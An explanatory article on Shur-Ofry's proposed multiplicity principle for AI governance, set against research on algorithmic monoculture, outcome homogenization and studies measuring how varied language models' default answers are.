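# Michal Shur-Ofry's multiplicity principle and the debates on algorithmic monoculture and homogenization by AI

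## What Shur-Ofry means by multiplicity, and her argument for it

Multiplicity is a proposed principle for governing artificial intelligence. Under it, when a question has several reasonable answers, an AI system would show the user more than one of them, or at least make clear that others exist. Michal Shur-Ofry, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, proposed it in *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* (*Indiana Law Journal*, volume 100, 2025, pages 1527 to 1565). She argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, steer their users towards the same popular answers and may narrow how people see the world, even when every answer is accurate.

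A draft she circulated under the same title in 2023 sets out the reasoning and evidence at length. In 2025 she applied the idea to Israeli policy in a Hebrew article, *מעבר לשקיפות* (*Beyond Transparency*), and to shared memory in an essay, *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory*. Computer scientists have a related worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the Hebrew article, Shur-Ofry calls her concern similar but not identical.

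### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units with an adjustable number on each connection. Developers first train it on huge quantities of text, such as web pages, books and encyclopedias. The network predicts the next word (or often a fragment of a word) in a passage, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next more probable. After enough rounds, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, including a question.

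Post-training then turns this text-predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same request. Developers use the rankings to train a second model to score answers, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. Human judgement therefore shapes the output through the choice of texts, the rankings and the way a product lays out its replies. Shur-Ofry concludes that no output, however reliable, can be a neutral picture of the world.

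The trained model writes a reply one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early on can change the rest of the reply, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words. Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T), where T is the temperature. In an invented example, a model asked for the best television series gives *The Sopranos* a probability of 60 per cent, *Breaking Bad* 30 and a Danish drama 10. At a temperature of 1, about ten users in a hundred would hear of the Danish drama. At 0.5 about two would, and at 2 about nineteen.

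### The principle and its scope

Shur-Ofry uses "multiplicity" to mean that users should encounter "multiple options, content, and narratives", or at least learn that these exist, and should get some encouragement to look further. The principle applies to questions that have more than one acceptable answer. Her examples are a recipe, a television recommendation and a list of important historical figures. It doesn't cover errors such as invented references and wrong sums. Much of the public debate about chatbots has been about such errors, and she thinks this has drawn attention away from the influence of good answers. In the draft, she defines the principle's scope mostly by example. This works well for television but less well for a contested question of history, where people may disagree about whether there is one right answer.

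A reply can meet the modest half of Shur-Ofry's definition, alerting users that a range of views exists, without meeting the demanding half, which is showing them those views. She reproduces two ChatGPT replies to a question about the most important people of the nineteenth century. One names Napoleon Bonaparte, Queen Victoria and Abraham Lincoln without qualification. The other names the same three people, but first says that the choice depends on one's perspective and criteria, and then adds that others may disagree. Although the second reply offers no other names, she prefers it because it alerts the user to a range of views.

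### The argument, premise by premise

Her case for the principle runs through five claims.

1. Default answers favour the popular. Most digitised text is in English or comes from Western countries, so that world fills the training material. Prediction from frequency then pulls answers towards whatever the texts mention most: the words "best television series" probably occur near *The Sopranos* far more often than near a little-known Japanese series. In the Hebrew article Shur-Ofry adds that a small culture's share of default answers may be even lower than its share of the training text.

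2. Users see one synthesized answer and tend to trust it. She names this the Multivac effect, after the supercomputer in Isaac Asimov's stories that answers anybody's question and whose questioners "had faith in it". A page of search results shows at a glance that thousands of other pages exist, whereas a fluent paragraph hides the alternatives. Users cannot see the human choices behind it either. People also tend to defer to machines (automation bias) and to treat a conversational program as if it were a person.

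3. Repeated exposure narrows worldviews and collective memory, which is a group's shared recollection of its past. The effect is cumulative. Nobody suffers a wrong when a chatbot recommends *The Sopranos*, but the same recommendation across a whole population could shift what people watch and whom they remember. Shur-Ofry expects the effect to grow as model-written text returns to the web and becomes training material for later models, a loop she calls "AI echo-chambers".

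4. This narrowing harms culture and democracy. Here she draws on older scholarship, from John Stuart Mill to the media theorist C. Edwin Baker, which holds that contact with unfamiliar tastes and opinions encourages tolerance and guards against extremism. Collective memory needs many voices too, since one event can mean different things to different groups. Her example in the Hebrew article is the bombing of Hiroshima, which Japanese and American memory hold differently.

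5. Existing AI principles do not address the problem. A duty to explain how a system works helps little, because a user with a satisfactory recipe has no reason to ask for an explanation. Rules against bias mostly protect individuals from discrimination, and she thinks it would be impractical and unjustified to treat every mainstream answer as biased. A secure, private and accurate system could still give everybody the same narrow picture.

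Shur-Ofry concludes that regulators and companies should add multiplicity to their lists of AI principles, and sketches ways to put it into practice through product design, a choice of competing models, and law.

In its weaker form, that popular answers come up most often, the first claim is plausible. The stronger form, that default answers are more concentrated than the culture they come from, needs measurement, because a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its sources would be no narrower than they are. In the invented example above, a temperature of 1 leaves the Danish drama with exactly the 10 per cent that the model gave it. Rare answers would become rarer only with a further change, such as a lower temperature or a post-training stage that rewards safe choices.

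The second claim was easier to make in 2023, when ChatGPT's replies usually came without sources. Shur-Ofry noted in the Hebrew article that some models had begun to cite their sources, though far from comprehensively. Links in a reply bring users closer to the material behind it if they follow them.

She has also qualified the fifth claim for Europe. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 refers to ethical guidelines that mention cultural diversity. Although the guidelines are not binding, she credits them with bringing the issue to the attention of policymakers and the industry.

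### The ChatGPT case studies

For evidence, Shur-Ofry tested ChatGPT in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after its release. In the first trial, forty people in Israel each asked it to name the three most important people of the nineteenth century, half in their own words and half in a set wording. The replies named thirteen people in total. Lincoln, Napoleon, Victoria and Charles Darwin each appeared in a majority of the replies, and the other nine, including Karl Marx, Florence Nightingale and Frederick Douglass, appeared less often. No Asian or African leader was named. She had no human answers for comparison, so the trial shows a Western slant but not whether people's answers would have been less slanted.

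The second trial did have comparisons. Twenty-six people asked ChatGPT what it considered the best television series of the past twenty years. They asked for one series, but every reply listed several, always including *The Sopranos*, *Game of Thrones* and *Breaking Bad*. All the series listed were Anglo-American. Shur-Ofry compared these selections with an equal number from the top of a Facebook thread in which a popular Israeli journalist had asked followers for their favourite series. She also asked the 26 participants for their own choice before they consulted ChatGPT, and compared their answers with an equal number of ChatGPT's earliest selections.

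| Source of the answers | Replies | Selections | Different series |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all replies | 26 | 211 | 21 |
| Facebook thread | 145 | 211 | 82 |
| ChatGPT, earliest selections | about 3 or 4 (estimated from the average list length) | 28 | 11 |
| Participants themselves | 26 | 28 | 18 |

About a third of the series in the thread came from outside the Anglo-American world, including Israeli, Turkish, Spanish and South Korean productions.

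Shur-Ofry says the case studies are illustrations and don't support any general, statistically valid conclusion. The most obvious confound is language, since the participants questioned ChatGPT in English while the thread was mainly in Hebrew, and Israeli viewers can add local programmes to the international hits. She replies that an English-speaking thread would have produced different titles, but probably still a longer and more varied list than ChatGPT's. This is plausible, but she did not test it properly. The commenters could also see one another's choices, which she argues strengthens her case because people who see what others like usually converge on it.

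Another difficulty is that ChatGPT's replies averaged about eight series each, while most people named one. The smaller comparison therefore sets 26 people against only three or four ChatGPT replies, which leave little room for variety. When the groups are matched by number of replies, the result reverses, with 26 ChatGPT replies containing 21 series and 26 people naming 18. Asking each person for eight favourites would have been a fairer test. The larger comparison is harder to dismiss, because three titles account for 78 of ChatGPT's 211 selections, and it seems unlikely that 26 people with eight choices each would agree so closely.

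Her third example came from an Israeli television item about cooking with ChatGPT. Asked to make spaghetti with meatballs kosher, the chatbot suggested leaving out the parmesan, and the chef on the programme was surprised that it had not suggested replacing the meat. Shur-Ofry tried something similar with a cheeseburger. The first suggestion was non-dairy cheese, and she got a vegetable patty only when she pressed for alternatives. A single anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it does show that what a model produces by default can differ from what it is able to produce, and her principle concerns the default.

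These trials all bear on the claim that default answers favour what is popular. Shur-Ofry did not measure what users came to believe or prefer, so the claim about narrowing worldviews rests on other grounds. The models she used are also long out of date. She kept the nineteenth-century and television examples in the published article, according to Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025). She and three colleagues also tested eight models in a broader experiment, *Growing a Tail* (2024).

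### Exposure diversity and diversity between users

The television figures also do not separate two meanings of "diversity." In the Hebrew article, Shur-Ofry uses the term "exposure diversity" for the range of content that one person actually encounters, as opposed to the range available. Diversity between users is how much the content one person sees differs from what other people see.

Suppose a hundred people ask for a good television series. If they all get the same list of ten, each person has ten options, so there is exposure diversity, but there is no diversity between users, and the whole group gets only ten series. If each person gets a single series and no two get the same one, the group gets a hundred series, but each person has only one option.

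ChatGPT's television replies were closer to the shared list. A user saw about eight titles, more than most friends would offer, but many were the same for everybody and all came from one part of the world. The count of 21 series against 82 mainly reflects how little the replies differed from one another.

Shur-Ofry's definition concerns exposure diversity, meaning the range of options that an individual user sees or knows to exist, so she rejects personalization as a remedy. A chatbot that has learned a user's tastes might recommend a Scandinavian series instead of *The Sopranos*, but she objects that the user would still see only one answer, which might just confirm existing preferences. Personalization can give different users different answers without showing any of them a wider range.

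The harm Shur-Ofry describes is broader than her definition of multiplicity. "If everyone is getting the same kind of mainstream answers from AI", she says in the Hebrew University announcement, the variety of voices and cultures people meet may shrink. This concern is about sameness across a population. In her essay on collective memory, she values diversity between users directly. She writes that even if each person consults only one or two models, a market with many models means that different people will come across somewhat different accounts of the past. Such a market could help a society keep several versions of its history in circulation without widening what any one person reads. Conversely, showing everyone the same list of ten famous hits would satisfy a rule requiring only that each answer include several options.

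## How algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization differ from her concern

Computer scientists who worry about sameness across a population have mostly studied decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry and her co-authors write that their focus is "not on algorithmic decisions that affect users" but on the range of content users encounter. They cite two papers on algorithmic decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, is about employers who make worse choices because they choose alike. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, is about people whom every decision-maker rejects.

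### How a better algorithm can produce worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even in normal times. The usual argument against monoculture is that a shared algorithm improves decisions in normal times but makes everyone who uses it fail at once when conditions change, just as a single pathogen can destroy a region planted with one crop.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, the same for both firms, which neither can observe. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm, and both methods make random errors. The two firms' evaluators err independently of each other. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. A firm chosen at random hires the top candidate on its list, and the other firm then hires the highest-ranked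 candidate still available on its own.

The theorem needs two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position.** Take two independent, equally accurate rankings that disagree about who is best. The first choice on either list must still be better, on average, than the second choice on that list. This makes an independent opinion valuable to the firm that hires second. On a shared list it always gets the second name, whereas with its own list it often gets the first.
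- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second must do better, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking and so left better people behind.

If both hold, then however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to adopt, whatever its rival does. But if both firms adopt it, their two hires are worth less in total than if both had kept their evaluators.

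For the proof, suppose a firm's rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm were only as accurate as a human, the firm would prefer its own evaluator, by the first condition, but if the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, the firm earns the same with either. By the second condition, that is less than its evaluator would earn if the rival also used a human. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms adopt it, but each still earns less than if both used human evaluators.

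The Mallows model, a standard way to generate rankings with errors, allows a worked example. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order and φ is between 0 and 1. A smaller φ means a more accurate ranking. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use the inverse of this φ.) Let three candidates be worth 3, 2 and 1, with φ at 0.5 for the humans and 0.46 for the algorithm. A human then puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. Each firm can expect a hire of the following value:

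| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

The algorithm is better in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each gets 2.236 instead of 2.241. The firm that hires first rises from 2.429 to 2.472, but the firm that hires second falls from 2.054 to 2.000, which is no better than drawing a name at random from the original three.

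The loss here is about 0.25 per cent, and the paradox occurs only when the algorithm's φ lies between roughly 0.450 and 0.468. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, both firms gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another three-candidate example, with a different kind of error, in which the loss is about 4 per cent. They also identify a well-known ranking model in which sharing has no effect. The theorem therefore proves that the harm is possible but gives little indication of how common it is.

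Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the damage is limited. For any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings, the best achievable total is at most twice the total in any equilibrium, where no firm would gain by switching its source alone. The proof considers the people hired in the best arrangement who, in an equilibrium, would already have gone to a firm that chose earlier. If they account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least half of the best, because it includes them. If they account for less than half, most of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and the firms could collect it by switching to the rankings they use in the best arrangement. Since no firm would gain by switching, they must already be getting at least that much.

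The ceiling depends on two assumptions. The first is that no candidate has a negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan had constructed cases with harmful hires in which the total goes from positive to negative, which makes a ratio meaningless. The second is that, with everybody else's position fixed, a ranking is at least as likely to put the better of two candidates higher as the worse one. If rankings can violate this second assumption arbitrarily, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Milder violations raise the ceiling gradually. If the right order of a pair is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong order, the ceiling is 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², or about 2.56 when δ is 0.2. Robert Kleinberg and his co-authors name systematic bias, including the biases of language models, as a realistic source of such violations. Even a factor of two would be disastrous in a real labour market,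 though the losses in the worked examples are far smaller.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Total hiring quality can be high while some applicants get no offers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues called this outcome homogenization. They hypothesized that when decision-makers build their systems from the same parts, such as training data, those systems will tend to fail the same people (the component-sharing hypothesis).

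They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose three employers each reject 20 per cent of applicants. If their decisions were independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of applicants would be rejected by all three. If the real figure is 8 per cent, the ratio is 10.

A high ratio does not show what caused it. If 8 per cent of the applicants lacked a licence that the job requires, three employers with nothing in common would also produce a ratio of about 10. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any finding of "too much" agreement depends on what one assumes independence looks like, and on which models and questions one includes. Many models will get some questions wrong simply because those questions are hard.

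Bommasani, Creel and colleagues avoided part of this problem by running controlled comparisons. They trained models on German credit records and American census data, giving the models either the same people's records or separate samples from the same population. Sharing records usually raised the ratio. The models' error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The effect was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check for racial disparities could miss it too.

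The results for foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, were mixed. The image tasks were to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph wore earrings or a necklace. Contrary to the prediction, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model. The researchers suspect that the models trained from scratch had picked up quirks of one small dataset. In text tasks, failures were more homogeneous when the researchers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top than when they adjusted the foundation model itself.

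*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later provided evidence from real hiring. It uses records on about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from pymetrics, a vendor that scored job applicants on how they played online games. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got a negative recommendation every time. Pymetrics recommended against 41.8 per cent of applications on average, and at that rate independent decisions would give about 3 per cent. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent got only negative recommendations, which is also more than independent decisions would give.

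The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections by different companies were close to statistically independent. The contrast with the pymetrics data is suggestive, but the economists had designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had less reason to agree. Real applicants differ in ability, which the pymetrics data don't separately measure, so some of those rejected everywhere may have been poor candidates for all the jobs they sought. However, when the researchers had the vendor run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52.

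Raghavan has since argued against the exclusion objection. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten people go without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one may change who those ten are. They also doubt that the same people would lose out year after year, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance.

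This seems right about the number of people without jobs, at least where the number of jobs is fixed. The reply about repeated exclusion depends more on how vendors behave. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly in January was judged on those results in every Pymetrics screening until December.

### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

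Employers could avoid sharing a vendor by each choosing a different language model, but this helps only if the models' judgements differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that part of this agreement may only reflect that some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

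They then simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank résumés and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview, but when the 20 firms used various language models, about 20 per cent got none. Every firm had the same job description, so some of these applicants were presumably a bad fit for all of them. Another simulation, in which each firm had one post to fill, supports part of Hedden and Raghavan's defence. When all firms used one model, the successful applicants got employers they liked better, because the same people received many offers and could choose.

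In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. They found that the models were similar, but that people rarely faced exclusion with no recourse. Changing the prompt produced some variety even within a single model. These findings need not contradict the 20 per cent in the résumé simulation, where each firm accepted only a quarter of the applicants for an identical job. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. If more accurate models still tend to share more errors, newer models may agree more.

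### Model multiplicity

"Multiplicity" in Gorecki and Hardt's title refers to model multiplicity, which has little to do with Shur-Ofry's principle despite the shared name. In machine learning, it means that many models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual cases. Suppose two models each judge 900 of 1,000 loan applicants correctly. If they err on different people, they disagree about 200 applicants, and whether one of those 200 gets a loan depends on which model the bank happened to pick.

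Lawyers have applied this idea to employment discrimination. Under American law, a hiring test that selects one racial group at a much lower rate than another can be unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. The employer can answer that the test serves a business need, but a challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory test would serve the same need. If many equally accurate models exist, some of them probably have smaller racial gaps. In a 2024 law article cited by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, Emily Black and colleagues argue that companies should therefore have a duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms. The future of this law is uncertain because a 2025 executive order called liability for unintended discrimination into question.

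Such a search may also be of limited help. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Allocation Multiplicity* that current methods find only some of the equally good models, and that structural biases can lead all of those models to treat certain qualified people as risky. Companies also do not automatically provide variety when it is available, and according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), standard training methods often fail to produce it without deliberate effort.

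Model multiplicity concerns the range of models a company could have used, while Shur-Ofry's multiplicity concerns the answers a user sees. A bank could compare hundreds of equally accurate models, choose the fairest, and still give each applicant a single decision. Equal accuracy also requires a correct answer to measure against, such as whether a borrower repaid. In *Growing a Tail*, Shur-Ofry and her co-authors deliberately chose questions for which they expected no correct distribution of answers.

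### The three concerns compared

| | Algorithmic monoculture | Outcome homogenization | Shur-Ofry's concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Decision-makers, and society through them | People subject to decisions | Users who ask questions, and their culture |
| What becomes uniform | Rankings and choices | Each person's results across institutions | The content that people encounter |
| Harm | Worse choices overall | Exclusion from jobs, loans or schools | Narrower worldviews and collective memory |
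| Measure | Total value of the choices made | Observed rate of universal failure divided by the expected rate | Number of different answers and how evenly they are spread |
| Remedy | Independent judgements, or one system that combines many | Monitoring across institutions, varied systems, some randomness | Several answers, or notice that others exist |

The distinctions are less clear than the columns suggest. Kleinberg and Raghavan open their paper with culture, quoting a newspaper columnist's complaint that people increasingly enjoy "more of the same songs, movies and TV shows", and they close it with a worry about potential hit songs that nobody discovers. But the paradox they prove is about hiring, and it does not carry over to television because it depends on scarcity, and recommendations are not scarce. A firm suffers when its rival takes the best candidate first, but any number of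 people can watch *The Sopranos*. If both firms in the worked example could hire the same person, the shared algorithm would help them both, giving each 2.472 instead of 2.429.

Another objection to monoculture, that it reduces exploration, is closer to Shur-Ofry's concern. Hedden and Raghavan consider it perhaps the most compelling objection. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality, each taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option does badly early on by chance, people can stop trying it and never learn that it is better. This happened more often when everybody shared one record than when separate groups each kept their own. A shared recommender could stop suggesting a good but obscure series in the same way. But in this argument, exploration matters because it helps people find the best option. Shur-Ofry values contact with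 unfamiliar works and opinions for its own sake, and would presumably still want it if everyone already knew which series was best.

Hedden and Raghavan also show that a shared system can use varied judgements. In their hiring simulations, a single algorithm that averaged many independent assessments did slightly better than firms that each relied on their own. But averaging would not serve Shur-Ofry's purpose, because it reduces many opinions to one ranking and hides the disagreement she wants users to see.

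Her concern does overlap with outcome homogenization when chatbots' answers mention some people and leave out others. A living novelist whom no chatbot recommends is in much the same position as an applicant whom every employer rejects, and a researcher could calculate the same ratio of observed to expected exclusion for novelists. Showing readers five names instead of one would help that novelist only if the extra names were those of less well-known novelists.

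## Whether language models narrow answers, opinions and culture

Shur-Ofry's first premise, that default answers favour the popular, is the easiest to test, because researchers can ask a model the same question many times and count the different answers. She did this with eight models in *Growing a Tail*, a paper written with Bar Horowitz-Amsalem, Adir Rahamim and Yonatan Belinkov. Between July 2023 and February 2024, they asked each model for three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. They repeated each question ten times, which gave about 30 answers per question from each model. For comparison, they used the first ten replies to posts on X that asked people the same questions. The posts asked people not to consult a language model or search engine. People and models were asked for lists of the same length, unlike in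 the ChatGPT trials of 2022 and 2023.

### How varied the default answers were

On the nineteenth-century question, six of the models averaged 4.3 different names in 30 answers. The ten people gave 25 different names in 28.

The researchers also measured entropy, which accounts for how evenly the answers are spread. If each answer i has a share p_i of the total, the entropy is −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, in bits. It is zero when every answer is the same, and log₂ N when N answers are equally common. An entropy of H bits is therefore equivalent to 2^H equally common answers. On the nineteenth-century question, the six models averaged 2.1 bits, equivalent to about four names, and the people scored 4.6 bits, equivalent to about 24.

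The researchers then tried three ways to get more variety: raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1, adding "answer from diverse perspectives" to the question, and pooling the answers of several models. The table gives the number of different answers.

| | Answers counted | Historical figures | Television series | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, default (average of six) | about 30 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
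| Six models pooled, default | 180 | 10 | 17 | 14 |
| Pooled, temperature of 1 | 171 to 180 | 19 | 37 | 30 |
| Pooled, request for diverse perspectives after the question | 179 or 180 | 21 | 33 | 21 |
| Pooled, with both | 179 or 180 | 37 | 66 | 41 |
| Ten people on X | 28 to 30 | 25 | 25 | 27 |

Pooling did little by itself, because the models kept giving the same names, but it helped much more when combined with the other two measures. The last two rows are not directly comparable, because the pooled models had six times as many chances to name something new. The maximum possible entropy is also higher for 180 answers (7.5 bits) than for 30 (4.9 bits). Even with that advantage, the pooled models had higher entropy than the people only on television, at 5.1 bits to 4.6.

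The extra television series added little geographical variety, since under every condition an average of at most 3 per cent came from outside the United States, Canada and Britain. The lists of historical figures changed a little more. With a higher temperature and the request for diverse perspectives, the share of women rose from 17 to 30 per cent, but the share of non-Western figures rose only from 9 to 12 per cent.

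Ten people who happened to reply on X don't represent humanity well. They could see earlier replies, and some may have avoided repeating them. But three later replies to the nineteenth-century question named nine people, seven of them new, so a larger sample would probably have widened the gap.

The default temperature of 0.3 is a more serious limitation, because it narrows the answers by itself. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.3 changes them to about 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04, and entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.83 bits. But temperature explains only part of the result. At a temperature of 1, the six models still averaged only 7.8 historical figures. The researchers used GPT-4 and Gemini through their ordinary chat pages, and these averaged five. Developers have since replaced all eight models.

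### Newer models

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues tested more than 70 later models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers measured similarity with an embedding model, which assigns similar lists of numbers to texts with similar meanings. Identical texts score 1. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, although both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

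Whether a similarity score is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two relevant answers to the same request will score far above that. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and found that pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, with 20 to 32 per cent scoring above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

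Counting ideas directly gives clearer results. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80 per cent of the replies compared it to a river, as did 90 per cent of replies from the 43 older models. However, replies about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody has shown that people asked the same question would give more original answers. Schaeffer and colleagues began to collect human answers but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

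The trend is more encouraging for factual subjects. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models released between 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, using 200 wordings. They split the replies into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and converted the entropy of the groups into an equivalent number of equally common claims. They call this number epistemic diversity, though it describes what models write, not what people believe. It rose over time in every family of models except Qwen. GPT-5 scored highest of the models, at 2,621, but the top pages of a Google search scored 3,110.

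A user who reads one reply doesn't see the variety counted in either total, and few people read forty search results. Still, the comparison suggests that newer models draw on a wider range of material than older ones, and that the web offers more. Models also gave more varied answers when they could consult web pages first, though the gain was larger for American topics than for most others. Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia. For five of eight countries, the claims overlapped significantly more with the English edition than with the local-language one, and the reverse was true for none. This supports Shur-Ofry's worry about smaller cultures more than her worry about variety in general, since overall variety has been increasing.

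### Why models favour popular answers

Shur-Ofry attributes the narrowness to prediction itself. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) take the same view in their research review, *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, writing that next-word prediction "favors high-probability continuations" and smooths over outliers.

The first stage of training, however, rewards a model for keeping the long tail of less common answers. The penalty for each word is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. Suppose that 50 per cent of texts that name a best television series choose one show, 30 per cent a second and 20 per cent a third. A model that predicts exactly those shares has an average penalty of 1.49 bits. If it instead predicts 81, 15 and 4 per cent, as in the temperature example, the average penalty rises to 1.92 bits.

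Real models learn the shares imperfectly, and probably do worst on things that texts rarely mention. Even a model that learned them perfectly would match the texts, which can differ from people's tastes. Published lists of the best series presumably repeat the same few hits more often than viewers' own favourites do, so the model's answers might still be less varied than those of ten people on X.

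Post-training is more likely than text prediction to make a model's answers narrower than the texts it learned from. In an early experiment, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote without AI, with help from a base model trained only to predict text, and with help from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model further trained on human feedback. The InstructGPT essays were the least varied in phrasing and main points. They used a similar range of single words to the other essays but repeated the same five-word phrases more often. Since the essays written with the base model were more varied, AI help in general cannot be the whole explanation.

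Both models are now outdated, but later studies report similar results. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, cites research in which post-trained models had less conceptual variety than their base versions and did worse at random choices and open-ended creative tasks. According to this research, changing the sampling settings does not close the gap, because the narrowing is built into the post-training data. Rios-Sialer argues that AI safety should prioritize the problem of homogenization, so the selection of evidence may favor that view.

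Language models' answers may narrow partly because of how they are scored during post-training. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several answers to the same request, and compared their ratings with those of reward models, the programs that do this scoring. The reward models agreed least with people when people thought the answers were about equally good or disagreed about them. A reward model may therefore prefer one of two answers that people like equally.

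Even a small preference can have a large effect. In the standard mathematical description of such training, it ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. If two answers start out equally likely, the reward model scores one 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1, the split goes from 50–50 to about 88–12. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether this caused the similarity they found. Post-training is probably not the only cause, since Wright and colleagues found less variety in larger models than in smaller ones and suspect that larger models memorize more.

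### Whether users rely on a single answer

Shur-Ofry's second premise, that users see one synthesized answer and tend to trust it, has less direct evidence behind it. Ghafouri (2025), in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence*, explains why such reliance could be a reasonable choice. A person compares the expected benefit of each method, minus its effort. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 points. If the person expects to be right 90 per cent of the time by working alone, and the effort subtracts 4 points, working alone is worth 9 − 4 = 5. If they expect to be right 80 per cent of the time by asking a chatbot, and the effort subtracts 1 point, asking is worth 8 − 1 = 7. The person asks the chatbot despite expecting more mistakes, so users could rely on it in the way Shur-Ofry fears without especially trusting it.

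Ghafouri also cites a study which found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 16 per cent in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Readers of the site can see several competing answers, so a move to private chats with a chatbot could reduce exposure diversity. The fall in activity does not show how much users trusted the chatbot's replies or whether they asked it for alternatives.

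### Effects on writing and cultural style

The third premise is that repeated exposure narrows people's worldviews. Output homogenization does not establish this epistemic homogenization, because a hundred people can get the same list of television series and go on watching what they watched before.

Sourati and colleagues argue that the two are connected by a loop in which people absorb the models' habits of expression and then write the texts that others read. They cite evidence that writing styles on Reddit and in scientific papers have become less varied as language models have spread. It is hard to tell from such evidence whether people have changed how they write or are pasting in what a model wrote. Only the first would be the kind of change Shur-Ofry describes.

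*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty, despite its title. No students used AI in the study. The researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 existing student essays under three different instructions, and had GPT-5 score the results. After rewriting, scores for cohesion (how well the parts of an essay connect) varied 68 to 78 per cent less. Much of this narrowing came from weak essays catching up. When the instruction was simply to improve the essay, the least cohesive third rose from 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and the most cohesive third from 3.5 to 4.1.

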